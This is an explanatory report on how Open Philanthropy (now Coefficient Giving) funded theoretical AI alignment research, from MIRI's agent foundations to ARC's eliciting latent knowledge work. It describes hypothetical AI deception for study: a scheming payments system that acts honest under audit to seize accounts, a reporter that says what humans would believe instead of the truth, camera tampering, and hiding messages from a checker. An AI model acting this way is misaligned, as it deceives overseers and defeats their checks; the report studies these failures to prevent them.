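# Open Philanthropy's funding of theoretical AI alignment research after agent foundations

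## The funder, and its grants to agent foundations

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American grantmaker and adviser to wealthy donors. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research and has funded AI safety since 2015. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organisation began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it changed its name, it had helped the couple give over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

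The new name reflects a wider set of donors. For most of its history the staff worked mainly as an outsourced office for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). In 2025 other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The word "open" had also referred to the organisation's unusual habit of publishing its reasoning, which it found hard to keep up as it grew. Some of its later grants to theory are therefore harder to follow, because they come with a paragraph of explanation rather than the thousands of words published with the early ones.

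### How a grant gets approved

A grant starts with an investigator, often the programme officer for the field, who talks with the potential grantee and works out a proposal. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy said investigations typically took one to three months. If the investigator finds the case strong, they write it up for senior staff, who discuss it and decide on "conditional approval", usually within a week or two. The organisation then recommends the grant to the body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. Of more than 3,500 grants recommended this way, over 99.5% went through. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes much the same sequence under the funder's new name, though the funder changed the approval step to move faster in its 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety.

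Mathematical research is awkward to fund because many people have to understand the case for it. Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process in its early years, described a "50/40/10 rule" in a 2017 update to her post on the subject. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner explains that senior staff should understand and agree with at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they need only be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needs only basic checks. The funder can therefore support work that its leadership cannot judge if it trusts the programme officer's judgement.

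### Alignment, with a small example

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. A network takes in numbers, combines them layer by layer, and outputs other numbers. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning means doing this with networks of many layers. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, and this causes most of the difficulty in alignment.

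A made-up company wants to catch fraudulent invoices with a network far too small for real use. The network has two inputs for each invoice: x₁ is 1 if no delivery matches the invoice, and x₂ is 1 if the supplier's bank account is abroad (otherwise each is 0). It outputs the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights, and the score should be 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest invoice. In the company's old records, every fraudulent invoice had both features and every honest one had neither. Training on these records therefore constrains only the sum w₁ + w₂, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits them perfectly.

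The company then takes on an honest foreign supplier. The goods arrive, so x₁ is 0, but the account is abroad, so x₂ is 1, and the score is w₂. A network with weights (1, 0) passes the invoice, while one with weights (0, 1) flags it as fraud, although no test on the old records could have told the two networks apart. The new supplier is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. How a network behaves on such new inputs is its generalisation.

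If both weights start at zero and the program adjusts them in the usual way, training raises them together and stops at (½, ½), because nothing in the records favors moving one more than the other. The tendency of a training process to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias. Anyone can work it out on paper for two weights, but nobody can yet do so for billions, and a good deal of alignment theory is an attempt to get closer.

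Scheming is a much worse version of the same gap. Suppose the toy is replaced with a highly capable system that approves payments by itself, and training has left it with an unintended goal, such as getting control of the company's accounts. If the system can tell an audit from an ordinary working day, its best plan is to flag every fraud during training and tests, and wait. Its record is then as clean as an honest system's, and the company can't tell from the training error which of the two it has.

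### What agent foundations asked

Agent foundations researchers study idealised reasoners and their goals rather than the training process. They often assume unlimited computing power, and try to work out what it would mean for such a reasoner to think and choose well. The main organisation doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013.

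One of its problems concerns software that rewrites itself. For example, an operating system might be allowed to replace its own code but never to overwrite a certain file. A cautious design would install a new version only with a proof that it will protect the file. But the new version will also rely on proofs to accept later versions, so the current version must show that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, the current version must in effect prove that this logic is trustworthy. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot approve even a copy of itself.

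Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on a partial solution in a 2015 paper. Their system assumes that n very large infinite sets ("inaccessible cardinals") exist, and whatever it proves is true provided that n + 1 exist. A program can then trust a successor that assumes one fewer of these sets, which can trust the next, until none are left. A referee in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) guessed that about 20 people in the world could have begun such a project immediately. The referee also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on any self-updating program.

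Two of the funder's advisers, in the same collection, doubted that the obstacle was real. They expected practical AI systems to reason by learned rules of thumb and to use formal logic only where it helped. One thought people would probably have to train systems to reason well and test their reliability by experiment. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, replied that he did not expect advanced AI to run on logic either. He considered logic the most convenient tool for studying a reasoner that cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows, and argued that if rules of thumb approximate something that fails, they will probably fail too. He traced the disagreement to two guesses. Compared with the advisers, he thought that alignment would be harder without a principled understanding of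 how a system reasons, and that basic research was more likely to change which kind of powerful AI arrives first.

Soares's comments also describe the problem that later brought MIRI more money. Someone who has seen many digits of π, and can't quickly compute more, should consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. But the digit is a mathematical fact, so a reasoner that obeys the standard rules of probability and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs must give each answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1. MIRI had one method that respected logical relations between claims and another that picked up statistical patterns, such as the one in the digits, but it had no way to combine them. Its 2016 result, "logical induction", did both in one framework. The method was far too slow to run in practice. Soares acknowledged this but didn't mind, because the aim was to define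 good reasoning of this kind.

In this report, "theory" means alignment research whose main output is definitions, theorems, conjectures or mathematical models about AI systems, even if experiments test them. Agent foundations is the part of theory that depends least on how today's systems are trained. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, counts as theory when it mainly produces a mathematical account of a network's structure and uses measurements to check it, but not when it produces a tool for inspecting models, even one that required a lot of algebra. Software verification, which uses a computer to prove that a program meets its specification, counts when researchers have to work out what safety means for an AI system or prove something new about such systems, but not when they run existing provers on ordinary code. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper is a close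 case because they built software, but it counts as theory because its main contribution is a result about how far a reasoner can trust its successors.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, giving $500,000 for one year, and published an unusually blunt explanation of why it did not give more. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for review, all of them in agent foundations. Four of the results had been written up as papers, and two of the funder's advisers reviewed each one. These advisers were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical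 induction, existed only as a talk, so Dewey and Christiano reviewed it without outside reviewers. Staff and advisers then met for a day.

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations. It also tentatively thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the clear exception. The funder likened the whole output to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. Complaints about MIRI itself included its undiplomatic communication and its lack of hands-on experience with machine learning.

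Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, for reasons that had little to do with the papers. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so the review's verdict might be wrong. MIRI had also described the alignment problem early, in writing from 2001 on, and had drawn other people into the field. Part of the grant was a thank-you for the staff time the review had taken. Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose one that would signal its attitude. After two years, it would want a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

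The review was a weak test of quality. The sample was small and leaned towards newer staff, at the funder's request. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the funder could learn very little from the low marks, and had no obvious way to find out whether MIRI had made progress. The judgement on relevance is more reliable, because it rests on a forecast about how AI would develop. Ten years on, the leading systems all come from deep learning. Nobody can yet say whether the 20-year part of the forecast will hold, but so far AI has developed much more like the scenario in which the advisers expected this work not to help.

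### Larger grants, on much the same view

| Award | Sum | Term | How the funder set the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | Staff judgement after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | Staff judgement, aiming at about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019, with an addition in November | $2,652,500 | two years | Average of committee members' votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | Average of committee members' votes |

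These grants add up to about $14.6 million in general support. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a separate project to help programmers move into AI safety. Not all of this money paid for agent foundations. MIRI (2016) announced even the first grant as support for both of its agendas, and grantees decide how to divide general support.

Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI in 2017 largely because a machine-learning researcher, highly regarded in the field and interested in AI safety, sent it a very positive review of logical induction. It had found nobody comparable who was as keen on MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a much firmer case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". By then it had also made more grants in AI safety,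 so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The grant was a long shot, but a reasonable one for a funder that expects most of its bets to fail. This reasoning does not address the advisers' point about deep learning, since a result can be excellent mathematics and still have no bearing on trained networks.

The later increases are even weaker evidence about the theory. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), Open Philanthropy reported that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. It repeated this almost word for word in 2020. The committee, made up of staff and trusted outside advisers, voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations in the effective altruism community, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had found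 it hard to understand these grantees well enough to hold them to account, and warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

MIRI had also grown since 2016, when it ran on about $2 million a year. The 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 money together came to $4.38 million a year. MIRI (2020) put this at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies spending of a little over $7 million a year. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6,243,750 as the foundation's part of the 2020 grant. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the remaining $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders covered his share.

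The 2020 grant appears to have been the last. Its two-year term ended in early 2022. The funder closed the committee that February and moved its work to two regular teams. The funder did not say on either of the last two grant pages whether MIRI had met the 2016 conditions.

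## How the funder decides whether a theory bears on deep learning

Open Philanthropy never published a single set of rules for judging theory. The closest substitutes are its two public calls for proposals, from 2021 and 2025, and what its staff have written about their work.

The funder's first call, a series of forum posts titled *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, was limited to "projects working with deep learning systems". It appeared in October 2021, a few months before MIRI's last grant ran out. Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 review of MIRI, wrote the main post with a colleague, Asya Bergal. They were concerned with futures in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks. Developers might train these networks on people's judgements of their behaviour, which could go wrong in several ways. People may be unable to judge complicated behaviour, or the system may learn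 to deceive them. A system may also learn the wrong goal (the worst version is scheming) without anyone noticing, because the goal leads to bad behaviour only in situations that training never covered.

Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years for work on interpretability, measuring risks, improving human feedback or making AI truthful. Theory was not one of these areas, though interpretability came closest, since Beckstead and Bergal hoped researchers would match small structures inside networks to algorithms that people can follow. Each applicant also had to explain how a good result would help avoid one of the failures above, and the funder promised to examine that explanation critically.

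Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the eventual total as $16.6 million. A few recipients, such as Surya Ganguli at Stanford and David McAllester at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, were better known for mathematical work on learning. Open Philanthropy listed Ganguli under interpretability and McAllester under measuring and forecasting risks.

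This was a crude test of what a project studied. A general theorem about learning can have consequences for neural networks, but its author would probably have had to pair it with work on an actual network to qualify.

### What the funder wanted from theory in 2025

By February 2025 the funder had much more detailed criteria. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, and a separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), described the 21 eligible research areas. Projects now had to study large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, or yield insights that could plausibly transfer to them. The second option allowed mathematics that didn't involve language models, provided the applicant could explain how it would apply to them.

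Most techniques for keeping AI safe rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely and not pursuing goals that reach far beyond its training. Open Philanthropy thought many of these techniques would fail as AI surpassed human ability, so it wanted research towards "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems" that would help people estimate how far to trust a given system. It drew a comparison with nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because engineers have validated theories of how they work.

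Two of the 21 areas came under this heading: estimating the probability of failures too rare to find by testing, and the theoretical study of inductive biases. Some theory also fitted into other areas. In the area on small, simplified networks ("toy models"), for example, the funder wanted researchers to test a hypothesis linking how well people understand a network's workings to how long a formal proof about its behaviour has to be.

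### Experiments first

In the guide, Open Philanthropy said that researchers should, wherever possible, answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments instead of mathematics. It made an exception for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as those that require an exhaustive search over everything a model might read or write.

Testing can easily miss a language model's rare failures. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts that are only 20 tokens long, so nobody can try them all. Random sampling helps only if failures are fairly common. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of catching it, so the testers would most likely report a clean record. Ten billion uses of the same model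 would produce about ten catastrophes.

The funder's other reason for theory was that people may come to distrust what their AI systems tell them. The scheming payments system is an extreme case, since a thousand more audits would give the same clean result as the first. Open Philanthropy said that both this problem and the difficulty of searching inputs and outputs may grow as AI becomes more capable. It therefore wanted theory that was more likely than the best experiments to keep working for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people).

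The default is a sensible way to divide up money. An experiment on an existing model can show within weeks that an idea is wrong, while a mathematician can work for years on a false picture of how networks learn. But if useful theory takes ten years to build, a funder that waits for experiments to fail before paying for it will get it too late. The exceptions reduce this risk, though the applicant still has to show that the question needs theory.

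### The "real-world validity" condition

Open Philanthropy also required theory projects to have "real-world validity". It ruled out theory that relies heavily on assumptions that won't hold in realistic scenarios. Researchers had to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims, and to do the kind of work that could feasibly apply to powerful systems like language models. This requirement appears in the guide's section on inductive biases, but its wording covers "theory work" in general.

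The invoice network shows how a result can depend on an unrealistic assumption. If both weights start at zero, training stops at (½, ½), sharing the weight equally between two features that fit the data equally well. But developers normally start a network from small random weights. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), training stops at (0.7, 0.3), because each step changes both weights by the same amount and preserves the gap of 0.4 between them. The honest foreign supplier then gets a fraud score of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The weaker claim that training leaves the gap between the weights unchanged still holds for this network, and the next question is whether anything similar holds for networks with several layers.

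Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test their theory regularly, first in toy models and then in real language models "as early as possible". It described this testing as nice to have, but made real-world validity a condition of eligibility.

The funder wants theory mainly for questions that experiments can't answer, but it also wants experiments to confirm the theory. For rare failures, researchers can begin with failures common enough to count by brute force, compare their estimates with the count, and move on to rarer ones, as the guide explicitly recommends. Scheming is harder because the case that matters is a system capable enough to hide its goals. A theory might predict the behaviour of small networks perfectly and still leave out whatever changes when a system understands that people are testing it.

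### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy marked its favourite research areas with a star, and areas where it would set a high bar with a dagger. It told applicants choosing between several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally pick one with a star. In the call's summary, eight of the 21 areas have stars and three have daggers. Seven of the starred areas consist mainly of experiments on existing models, and the eighth is about estimating rare failures.

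Open Philanthropy (2025) also posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The marks differ between the versions.

| Area | Summary in the call | Summary on the forum | Full description, in the guide and on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare failures | Star | Star | No mark, but a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds |
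| Inductive biases | No mark | No mark | No mark |
| Conceptual clarity, including the nature of agency | Dagger | Dagger | Dagger |
| "Moonshots": entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence | Dagger | No mark | Dagger |

These look more like editing slips than changes of policy. The text on rare failures probably explains the missing star, since the funder was keen on the area mostly for people with the right training. The forum's full description of moonshots includes the same warning about a high bar as the guide, so someone who read only the forum summary would have got the wrong impression.

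The marks aren't a ranking of which research matters most. Open Philanthropy wrote that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and that its priorities would probably change.

### Four proposals under the test

A team proposes to estimate how often a small language model will produce a forbidden output when its prompts are drawn from a precisely specified random source. The proposal meets every condition because the failure is too rare to measure by sampling, the team is studying a real network, and it can check its method on failures that are common enough to count. This is the funder's favourite kind of theory proposal, but its estimate holds only for the random source the team specified. The estimate could be wrong in deployment because real use may differ from anything seen in testing, which is one of the funder's reasons for worrying about rare failures.

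A study of inductive biases is harder to connect to deep learning, and much depends on its details. It might start from the "speed prior", an idealised preference for computations that take fewer steps. A scheming system has to work out whether it is being tested and how to respond, while an honest system can go straight to the task. If training favours quicker computations, it may also favour honesty. Open Philanthropy suggested a project on whether this idea has an analogue in realistic descriptions of training. Many networks apply the same number of layers to every input, so it isn't clear what "quicker" would mean. A researcher could try counting the layers that a solution needs, train small networks on tasks with both a short and a long solution, and see which one they learn. If the result holds up, the researcher could repeat the test on a language model.

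That version meets the real-world condition. A theorem about the speed prior would not meet it without such a link to training, and neither would a result about networks with infinitely wide layers, where the mathematics of training is much simpler. The funder asked specifically for work on how real deep learning differs from such limits, including those of singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that later grants supported. The default of trying experiments first is a bigger obstacle. Researchers can often find out how a current model generalises by testing it, so the argument for theory is strongest for questions such as how likely scheming is to arise by itself. According to Open Philanthropy, people had discussed that question without strong theoretical foundations.

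Open Philanthropy also concluded, on purely mathematical grounds, that anyone who wants to explain why networks generalise better than worst-case theory guarantees has to say what is special about real data. By the no free lunch theorem, no learning method does better than any other on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible pattern in the data. In the invoice example, a network that rightly passes honest foreign suppliers would be wrong in a world where such suppliers are fraudulent, and the old records fit both worlds.

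Fallenstein and Kumar's result on programs that trust their successors is a theorem about idealised agents. No experiment on a language model could prove it, so the experiments-first default doesn't count against it. But it fails on real-world validity, because developers don't wait for a formal proof before they update a neural network. It also contains no claim about trained networks to check. Writing a small program that satisfies the theorem's assumptions would only show that the program fits the theorem. Soares argued in 2016 that such ideals are still informative if practical reasoning approximates them. Under the 2025 condition, the applicant would have to show that approximation in something like a real network.

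Such a theorem might still have qualified under the daggered area on conceptual clarity. Open Philanthropy said it might also support basic research on agency there, including research on which superintelligent minds would be "reflectively stable", roughly meaning that they would keep their goals and ways of reasoning if they could change them. Fallenstein and Kumar were studying a similar question. Open Philanthropy required applicants in this area to have a deep knowledge of earlier work and a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult problems, and it preferred but did not require contact with experiments.

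A theory of what an agent is falls in the same daggered area but can satisfy that preference better. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, whom the funder cites, roughly define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A researcher can test for this by putting a trained system in a simulated world, changing what its actions do, giving it a chance to adapt, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Open Philanthropy suggested testing ideas about agents in complex artificial environments where some agency emerges without anyone designing it. A definition that gives no way to tell agents from other systems could still qualify, but only on the applicant's record.

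### Reasons for the high bar

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its caution about conceptual work. First, the topic had long had an appeal "out of proportion to its tractability". On agency in particular, it wrote that progress had been extremely difficult and cut off from real AI systems, partly because researchers were thinking about powerful systems that didn't exist yet. Second, Open Philanthropy might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones.

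The first reason is a judgement about the research, which someone could dispute by pointing to progress. The second is about the people reading the applications, so a rejection on those grounds is no evidence against the theory, and a strong proposal might fare no better than a confused one. The funder had voiced a similar doubt about its 2016 review of MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave the same warning about its own expertise when discussing moonshots, and added that the topic had failed to make clear progress. To help with this, it offered a "planning grant" of three or six months for applicants to develop their idea, talk to advisers and look for partners. Such a grant lets a funder learn more about an idea without paying for the whole project, but someone still has to judge the full proposal at the end.

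One reader of the forum version complained instead that the call said very little about how to build an AI system that does what its developers intend. To this reader, most of the areas seemed to concern evaluation, or basic science that might be useful later. The reader thought estimating rare failures could help if developers also trained models to lower the estimate, but noted that the funder hadn't made this a central aim. This is a fair criticism of the relevance test, because a theory can be true of real networks, and well tested on them, without giving anyone a way to make them safer. In 2021 the funder required every applicant to explain how their project would reduce risk. In 2025 it required only people proposing moonshots to explain how their proposal connected to the funder's motivations, and said it might ask other applicants to do the same.

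### The people who judge the mathematics

Jake Mendel, then a new employee, had a large influence on the guide's wording. He joined the funder in November 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*. He had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and has a master's degree in mathematics from Cambridge. About three months after joining, he posted the guide on the forum with his colleagues Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro, according to the list of posts by jake_mendel.

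A year into the job, Mendel described it in a post meant to attract applicants, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025). Before joining, he had spent most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas". As a grantmaker, he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching research to promising people and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. For example, the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something much larger, and they went on to found Theorem, a formal software verification company.

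Mendel called the funder's strategy for technical safety grants "underdeveloped". He wrote that if readers wished it funded something it didn't, there was a good chance that the team lacked either the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. The team then had three grant investigators. Its grants and staff had both roughly tripled over the previous year.

Another grantmaker at the organisation commented under Mendel's post that they thought its interpretability and theory grants would have been "fewer in number and less impactful" without him. Mendel had contributed to the parts of the 2025 call on those subjects, which brought in better proposals, and had suggested projects that the colleague wouldn't have thought of. He could evaluate applications in these areas faster and was more comfortable defending them to others, so the team made more grants of more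 kinds. He was also better at picking good applications.

The point about defending grants fits Toner's 50/40/10 rule, because senior staff can more easily imagine agreeing with a grant if the investigator can explain the mathematics.

Both writers were trying to recruit people, so they had a reason to exaggerate how much one hire can matter, though the admission doesn't flatter their employer. Mendel wrote that when he got his offer he was the only candidate left, and the funder had no one else to hire if he refused. If his colleague is right, the amount of theory that the field's largest funder could support in 2025 depended heavily on one person's choice of job. Such posts are hard to fill because most people with the right background would rather keep doing research. Coefficient Giving was still recruiting in 2026, and *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post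 for its AI teams, describes a similar shortage among AI safety donors generally. According to Coefficient Giving, Mendel is now senior programme officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects", a title that doesn't mention theory.

A critic of the funder also commented under Mendel's post, after three calls with its staff. The critic had come to think that the funder could, as an institution, fund what people with a strong technical grasp of the hard parts of alignment would recommend. It mostly didn't, the critic thought, because most of its grantmakers lacked that grasp, though some, including Mendel, had a fair amount of it. The critic blamed this partly on inertia but mainly on a lack of good conversations, since most people who talk to the funder want money for something specific, which makes it hard to learn from them. In the critic's view, the people who could give such recommendations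 were also often bad at describing the experimental approach in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers probably found them frustrating and gave their views too little weight.

The critic's post was apparently *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. The critic thought Open Philanthropy relied too much on visible signs of merit, and urged it to hire some of the "very rare people who can evaluate conceptual research on technical merit". The critic also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, having helped projects that took money from some of the funders under review.

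Neither Mendel nor his colleague answered the critic in the comments, but the colleague wrote there that the team was probably neglecting other areas as large as interpretability and theory, and needed more people to open them up. So the two sides agree that missing expertise keeps some good work from getting money, though they may not agree on who has that expertise. The critic sent the funder a list of about ten people, chosen partly for their view of which problems in alignment are hard. That view is disputed, and experiments can't yet settle the matter. The critic conceded in an earlier post that the real test of a grantmaker's judgement, whether advanced AI turns out well, will come too late to be useful. A funder that can't assess a theory of agency will have much the same trouble assessing the person it hires to do so. Many of the people on the list also didn't want to give up their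 research. The critic suggested making them regrantors instead, each with a budget from the funder to give away on their own judgement.

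## The Alignment Research Center's first programme: eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC is a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, but it starts from trained networks instead of idealised reasoners. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out ARC's first big problem, which was how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy at the time.

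### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera and a large array of locks and other devices, which people can't operate well enough to stop a clever thief. Developers therefore train a network, the predictor, to take in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predict the footage that would follow. A search program tries many sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

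Some sequences of actions produce footage in which the diamond appears safe because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. Developers could add more cameras to guard against this tampering by their own AI, but a capable enough system might fool those too.

The predictor seems to "know" about the tampering, since it correctly predicts the camera's footage even when that footage no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and they call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They propose giving the predictor a second output, the "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

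### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering it tries is blatant, and people label what happened. The developers then hope the reporter will stay honest in cases people can't follow. But at least two very different reporters would score perfectly in this training.

Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator. It converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The other reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

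If z is the predictor's internal state, v the predicted footage and a the actions, the translator computes some function T(z) and the simulator some function H(v, a). In every training case the person can tell what happened, so T(z) = H(v, a). The two functions give different answers only in cases like the one in the last row here.

| What happens | Camera shows | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
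|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Diamond | Yes | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture perfectly | Diamond | No | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The simulator can reason very well and still be wrong. Suppose people believe that 90% of attempted thefts fail, 9.9% succeed and are visible on camera, and 0.1% succeed with perfectly faked footage. If the footage shows a diamond, the chance that it is still there is 0.9 / 0.901, or about 99.9%. The simulator will report that figure even if the predictor's internal state contains every step of the fake.

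As with the invoice network, whether training produces the simulator or the translator depends on its inductive bias. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If a person wrongly labels a stolen diamond as safe, the simulator gives the same wrong answer and scores better than the translator.

### Builder and breaker

ARC's method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where that strategy could produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible, but if that fails, the builder needs a new strategy. To win, the breaker needs a clear-cut failure, in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer despite being able to interpret the question and having the information to answer it correctly.

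Christiano and colleagues usually let the breaker assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for each. The translator maps the predictor's variables onto the human ones, while the simulator carries over only the footage and the actions and infers the rest using the human net.

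The builder's first improvement is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets some answers wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the translator in training, but fails when the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

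The builder then lets AI assistants teach people new science, so that they know about the transistors. But training a network may take much less computing power to acquire knowledge than any process that people can follow. ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computing power than training the unsafe system, and explaining everything the predictor has learned could need far more. In a third strategy, the builder skips the science and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the footage. The best such picture might not include the concept of a "diamond", and then nobody could use it to label the answers.

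None of this shows that a real network would become a human simulator. The breaker needs only one plausible story to win, however unlikely, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They accept that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but think it would be odd for a method that fails on Bayes nets to work on real networks. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims a method will always work, but it is less persuasive to a developer who wants to know whether a method will probably work on next year's model.

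ARC insists on the worst case because it shares the worry Open Philanthropy voiced in 2025 that many methods will fail as AI becomes more capable than people. It also thinks there may be little warning. Working on paper is also fast, but ARC acknowledges that it may completely miss strategies that exploit helpful structure in real networks. Open Philanthropy takes nearly the opposite approach by default, trying experiments first.

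### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, according to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, none above $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*.

Since new labels hadn't worked, most of these ideas add a penalty or reward that favours the translator even when both reporters give the same answers in training. One idea was to reward a reporter for varying its answers. A safe vault and a hacked one can produce identical footage, so the simulator must give the same answer for both, but the translator can tell them apart. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. In the example above, it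 would answer "gone" for about one in every 900 videos that show a diamond, regardless of whether the diamond was gone. ARC had already listed this trick, so the best proposals of this kind got only honourable mentions.

The approach with the most names beside it on ARC's list of winners is a related one, which rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. One of the names is Ramana Kumar, co-author of the 2015 paper on programs that trust their successors. Random answers wouldn't help the second AI, but a dishonest reporter could still help it by hiding messages in its choice of words or, if the rules prevent that, in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

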